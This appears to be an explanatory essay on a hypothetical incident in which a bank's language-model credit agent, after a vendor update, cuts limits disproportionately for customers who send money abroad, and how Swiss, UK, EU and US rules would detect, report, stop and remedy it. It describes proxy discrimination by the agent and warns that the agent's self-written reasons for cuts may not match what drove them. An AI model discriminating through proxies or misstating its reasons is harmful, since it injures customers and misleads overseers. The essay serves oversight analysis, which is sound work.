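In this invented incident, a bank has 400,000 customers with a credit card or an overdraft, and every month its AI agent reviews their accounts and raises, keeps or cuts their credit limits. The bank built the agent itself on a vendor's language model. About 40,000 of the customers regularly send money to relatives abroad, and most of them belong to ethnic minorities. They repay as reliably as other customers with similar incomes.

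The vendor then updates the model, and the agent begins to treat regular transfers abroad as a sign of financial strain. The agent has no data on ethnicity, but the transfers act as a proxy, or stand-in, for it.

| Customers | Limits cut per month before the update | Limits cut per month after it |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 who send money abroad | 800 (2%) | 2,000 (5%) |
| 360,000 others | 7,200 (2%) | 6,120 (1.7%) |
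| All 400,000 | 8,000 | 8,120 |

An alarm on the total number of cuts would not go off, because the total rises by only 120. No single cut looks wrong either, because customers who support relatives do have less money left at the end of the month. An employee reading one file would probably agree with the agent. But the update causes 1,200 extra cuts a month among the 40,000, or about 40 a day.

Cutting a credit limit can hurt a customer who never misses a payment. If she owes 1,500 and her limit falls from 3,000 to 2,000, she goes from using half of it to three-quarters, which other lenders may see as a warning sign.

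Suppose this happens in Switzerland, the UK, an EU country and the United States, under the law of early December 2026. Several relevant rules start in 2027, so the date of the update matters too.

### Before the update goes live

The bank's best chance of catching the fault is to run the new version on last month's accounts and compare the two groups before the agent changes any real credit limits. None of the four regimes requires a supervisor to approve the update, so the outcome depends on what each one requires the bank to do without being asked.

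In Switzerland, FINMA's circular *Operational risks and resilience* (2022) expects a bank to assess the risks before any major change to its systems. The bank should also test technology it buys, according to how critical it is. The circular interprets a binding ordinance, and the executive board is responsible for compliance. But it defines operational risk as the risk of financial loss to the bank, and other damage counts only if it could lead to such a loss. A bank could therefore rate the update as low-risk because unfair limits would cost it little. FINMA's Guidance 08/2024 mentions bias but is not binding.

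In the UK, the Consumer Duty obliges the bank to check whether some groups of customers do worse than others. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful, even if the bank did not intend that effect, unless the bank can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither prescribes a test before an update, but a bank would struggle to justify a practice it had never examined.

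The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) also requires UK banks, from 18 March 2027, to keep a register of their important suppliers and notify regulators of significant changes to those supply arrangements. A routine model update probably would not count as a change to the arrangement, but the register would help the FCA find other banks that depend on the same vendor.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms' technology, sets a binding requirement to test and approve software changes. But a bank could confirm that the new version runs reliably without comparing the two groups. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will also require checks for bias, and a new conformity assessment if the update is a substantial modification. The July amendments widened the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias, according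 to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The US bank has the least guidance, because SR 26-2 does not cover agents. If an ordinary statistical model set the limits, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies would suggest checking the vendor's product and monitoring its results. A US lender also generally may not ask credit card applicants about their race, so it has to estimate race from surnames and addresses before it can compare groups.

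### The first days

If the bank misses the problem and the update goes live, it has nothing to report, so no supervisor knows either. Whether anyone notices depends partly on how staff review the cuts. In a random sample of 200, about 49 would involve customers who send money abroad, compared with 20 before the update. Reviewers would see the increase at once if they sorted the sample by payment habits, but they might approve every cut if they read the files one by one. Even 3,000 tests without a failure would prove little if reviewers judged each decision separately.

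US law is the most specific about what the bank must do at this stage. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), treats a cut to an individual customer's limit as an "adverse action", except in some cases such as default or an inactive account. The bank must notify the customer within 30 days and give the main reasons or explain how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the ones the bank relied on.

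If 2,000 letters a month cite transfers abroad, customers, their lawyers and bank examiners can all see the pattern. If the letters instead cite a high balance, the bank has broken the notice rule, regardless of intent. A bank that asks the agent to write its own explanations risks breaking the rule this way, because a language model's account of its reasoning may not match what drove the decision.

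Under Swiss, UK and EU data protection law, customers can ask for a person to review some automated decisions. The reviewer looks at one file, sees a customer with little money left at the end of the month, and will probably confirm the cut. This right does not require anyone to look for a pattern across files.

### Discovery

On day 45, an employee who handles complaints notices that many come from customers who send money abroad. By then the update has caused about 1,800 extra cuts. Each regime now has a deadline for telling the supervisor, but legislators and supervisors wrote most of these reporting duties with outages and cyberattacks in mind.

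| Reporting duty | Trigger | Deadline | Does it cover the credit agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss supervision act, Article 29 | An incident of substantial importance to supervision | Immediately | Probably |
| Swiss circular on operational risk | A technology incident that significantly disrupts critical processes | Without delay | Probably not |
| UK Principle 11 and general notification rules | Anything the FCA would reasonably expect to know | Immediately for the most serious matters | Yes |
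| UK incident rules, from 18 March 2027 | An operational incident that puts consumers, firms or markets at serious risk | At most 24 hours after the bank decides that it qualifies | Doubtful |
| EU, DORA | A major technology incident | 4 hours after the bank classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, including a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if it is widespread | Probably, from 2 December 2027 |
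| US 36-hour rule | A computer incident that materially disrupts the bank | 36 hours after the bank decides that it qualifies | Almost certainly not |

The FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) defines an incident as something that disrupts a service to an outside user or affects the security or accuracy of that user's data, such as a failed upgrade that shuts down a mobile banking app. The agent never stopped working, and the bank could argue either way about whether an unfair credit limit counts. FINMA's 24-hour deadline is for severe cyberattacks, according to FX News Group's *Swiss FINMA publishes guidance on cyber risks*, and nobody attacked the agent.

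Even a deadline in hours can depend on judgement. The UK's 24 hours start when the bank decides that the incident risks "intolerable" harm to consumers. The bank must report as soon as practicable once it reasonably believes that the threshold has been met, but it could take two weeks to reach that belief. Some firms asked for numerical thresholds, but the FCA refused because its rules cover firms of very different sizes. DORA's deadlines are stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a second report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the latest interim report.

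The Swiss and UK supervisors would probably hear about the agent through general reporting duties. In Switzerland, Article 29 of the *Financial Market Supervision Act* requires both the bank and its audit firm to report. US banks have no equally general duty to volunteer such problems, so a US examiner might learn of this one only by asking or from a complaint.

Article 73 of the AI Act is the only duty in the table aimed partly at discrimination. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a very similar example, a credit-scoring system that excludes people who have names from a certain region or live in certain neighbourhoods. But under the draft, only infringements that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a "large scale" count, and it gives no number, so the bank would have to decide whether 1,800 customers are enough. The deadline could also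 fall from 15 days to two if the breach harmed people in several EU countries at once, because it might then qualify as widespread.

Because banks already report incidents under DORA, they have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The provider must report, and in this case that is the bank because it built the agent. If the bank had bought the whole agent, the vendor would have to report. Under the draft guidance, the bank would have to report instead if the vendor did not answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*. AFME (2025), which represents banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale markets, complained that it was unclear whether large-scale reporting also applied to deployers.

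The Article 73 duty probably has nothing to apply to yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and a credit agent does not legally become one until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the sections of the Act that the July amendments postponed, and Article 73 is not in any of them.

### The order to stop

The bank can switch the agent off within minutes, faster than any supervisor could, and leave credit limits unchanged until staff take over. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the authority has seven days to act after receiving the bank's report. If the bank took the full 15 days to report and left the agent running until the authority acted, the agent would make about 880 more unfair cuts.

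After a serious incident in the EU, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation until it has told the authorities. Restoring last month's version might count as such a change, since the draft guidance mentions software updates and changes to logs. The bank would be safer switching the agent off, saving a copy with its logs, and contacting the authority before restoring anything.

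The supervisor's powers matter if the bank refuses. Its managers might, for example, believe that transfers abroad help predict missed payments and want to keep the new version.

In the UK, the FCA can impose a requirement on the bank, such as suspending the agent, with immediate effect if the case is urgent. The bank can challenge the requirement before a tribunal. The FCA can also require a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person, at the bank's expense. Because the Consumer Duty covers poor outcomes for a group, the FCA does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

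FINMA cannot impose fines, but it can order the bank to comply with the law. Under the *Financial Market Supervision Act*, it can also send in an investigating agent at the bank's expense, and the agent can act in place of the bank's managers. If the bank ignores an enforceable ruling after a warning, FINMA can have the work done and bill the bank. However, FINMA can use these powers only if there has been a breach. Switzerland has no general law against unintended discrimination by private lenders, and its criminal law covers only deliberate refusals of service. FINMA would therefore have to argue that a bank with adequate risk management would have caught the problem.

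EU law against racial discrimination covers access to services and, like UK law, does not require intent. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice found that a Bulgarian electricity company's practice of putting meters out of reach only in a mainly Roma district could be discriminatory. The consumer credit rules that began to apply in November 2026 also forbid discrimination against people who hold a credit agreement. National authorities and courts can enforce these laws now. Banking supervisors can also restrict a bank's business, but mainly to protect its soundness, which 1,800 unfair limits hardly threaten. From December 2027, the AI Act will let the authority require the bank to correct or withdraw the agent.

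US agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices, but finding one is difficult. For decades, US authorities also used ECOA against practices that harmed a protected group without good reason, even if the lender intended no harm. This is called disparate impact, or the "effects test". In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer credit regulator, removed the test from Regulation B, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

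Nobody at the bank intended to discriminate. It is less clear whether keeping the new version after day 45 would amount to intent. In a 1979 case about job preferences for military veterans, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If courts applied that test to the bank, managers who kept the agent because they thought it predicted missed payments could argue that they had acted in spite of the effect.

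Other routes are open but less certain. In 2022 the CFPB tried to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, which would not have required proof of intent, but a federal court in Texas ruled against it in 2023. The agencies could call the bank's testing unsafe or unsound, though the bank has lost little money. The clearest breach may be in the notices. If they misstated the reasons for the cuts, an agency could order the bank to correct them, which would force it to find out what the agent was doing. Unless the bank consents, a formal order normally requires a hearing 30 to 60 days after the agency serves notice. At 40 extra cuts a day, the agent would make another 1,200 to 2,400 in that time.

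The CFPB's reading of the law may not last. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that fair housing and community groups and two firms that test lenders for bias sued in May 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. They did not seek a preliminary injunction to stop the rule taking effect in July, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Some states apply the effects test under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that its use of colleges' loan default rates put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The default rates were a proxy, much like the transfers abroad.

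### Redress

By day 45, the agent has cut the limits of about 3,000 customers who send money abroad. Some 1,200 would have lost part of their limit anyway, and the letters don't show which. The bank can find out by running the old version on the same accounts. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, it is probably fairest to restore all 3,000 limits and review the accounts again. The bank should also correct what it has reported to credit agencies, since the lower limits may already have affected customers' other loans.

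UK customers have the most routes to compensation. If the bank finds it has harmed customers, the Consumer Duty requires it to act, which can include compensating them. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the FCA can order restitution. Customers can also sue under the Equality Act, but if the discrimination was unintentional, the court must consider other remedies before awarding damages.

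EU customers can seek compensation in national courts under discrimination or data protection law. The AI Act will not add a right to compensation, but it will let people ask the bank to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision about them.

In Switzerland, FINMA can confiscate profits from a serious breach, and the money can go to the people who lost out rather than to the state. But lower limits mean less lending, so there may be no profit to confiscate. Customers can take their case to the banking ombudsman, who mediates but cannot impose a decision, or to the civil courts, where there is no general class action.

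US customers can sue under ECOA for their losses, though they would need to show intent or a faulty notice. Punitive damages can reach $10,000 for an individual or, in a class action, a total of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. Shared among 1,800 customers, $500,000 is about $278 each.

### The four regimes against the five tests

| Test | Switzerland | UK | EU | US |
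|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the regime cover conduct nobody foresaw? | Yes, through the bank's duty to manage risk, but it has no general law on unintended discrimination by lenders | Yes, through the Consumer Duty and the Equality Act | Yes, through discrimination law now and the AI Act from December 2027 | Partly. Federal credit law now focuses on intent, and model guidance leaves the agent out |
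| Does someone notice? | Only if the bank chooses a measure that compares groups | The bank must compare groups, but chooses how | The bank must look for bias from December 2027 | Letters give reasons for each cut, but nobody has to add them up |
| Can someone stop it in time? | The bank in minutes, FINMA by ruling | The bank in minutes, the FCA by an immediate requirement | The bank in minutes, and from December 2027 an authority within seven days of a report | The bank in minutes, an agency usually by consent or after a hearing |
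| Is someone answerable? | The bank, and a manager whose own conduct caused a serious breach | The bank and a named senior manager | The bank, as both provider and deployer | The bank, if an agency or customer can show a breach |
| Can the bank know in advance what it must do? | Little beyond general expectations | The outcome, but not how much testing is enough | The steps and deadlines, but not the meaning of "appropriate" or "large scale" | What the letters must contain, but not how to control the agent |

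Much of the difference between the columns comes from laws that financial supervisors did not write. FINMA can appoint someone to run part of a bank, but it has no discrimination rule for this case. The US can demand a reason for every credit cut, but the CFPB no longer treats an unfair pattern as a breach unless it was intentional.

### If the agent belongs to the customer

In a variant with one fact changed, the agent is an app that a customer installs herself, made by a technology company with no financial licence. It reviews her borrowing every month, applies for credit cards and moves balances between them. After the same model update, it starts steering people who send money abroad towards more expensive cards, because it predicts that cheaper lenders will refuse them. Each lender sees an ordinary application for its own card and approves it correctly, so no lender has an incident to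 report.

In Switzerland, FINMA has little role because it supervises licensed firms. The cantons license businesses that arrange consumer credit, so the company may need a cantonal permit. Data protection law still applies.

In the UK, a company that introduces people to lenders as a business probably needs the FCA's authorisation for credit broking, and operating without it is a crime. But an app that only suggests which card to pay off first may fall outside financial regulation. Its users would then not have the protections of that regulation, but the Equality Act would still protect them because it applies to anyone who provides a service to the public.

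The AI Act covers the company whether or not it has a financial licence. Choosing a card for a user is probably not the same as assessing her creditworthiness, so the company could argue that its app is not high-risk, even though the app predicts which lenders would refuse her. DORA would not normally apply to the company, but national rules on credit intermediaries and discrimination might. If the AI Act classes the underlying model as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, the model's developer must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office.

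In the US, the bank agencies lose their direct authority, but the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can still act against unfair or deceptive practices. ECOA also bans discrimination by businesses that regularly refer applicants to lenders, but it doesn't require those businesses to explain adverse actions. The person steered to the expensive card was never refused a cheaper one, so no lender has to send her an explanation.

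A single lender might notice that many of its expensive cards go to people who would have qualified for cheaper ones, but only if it checked. The technology company could compare all its users, but no financial supervisor is likely to ask it to unless the law treats the company as a credit broker or its app as high-risk.
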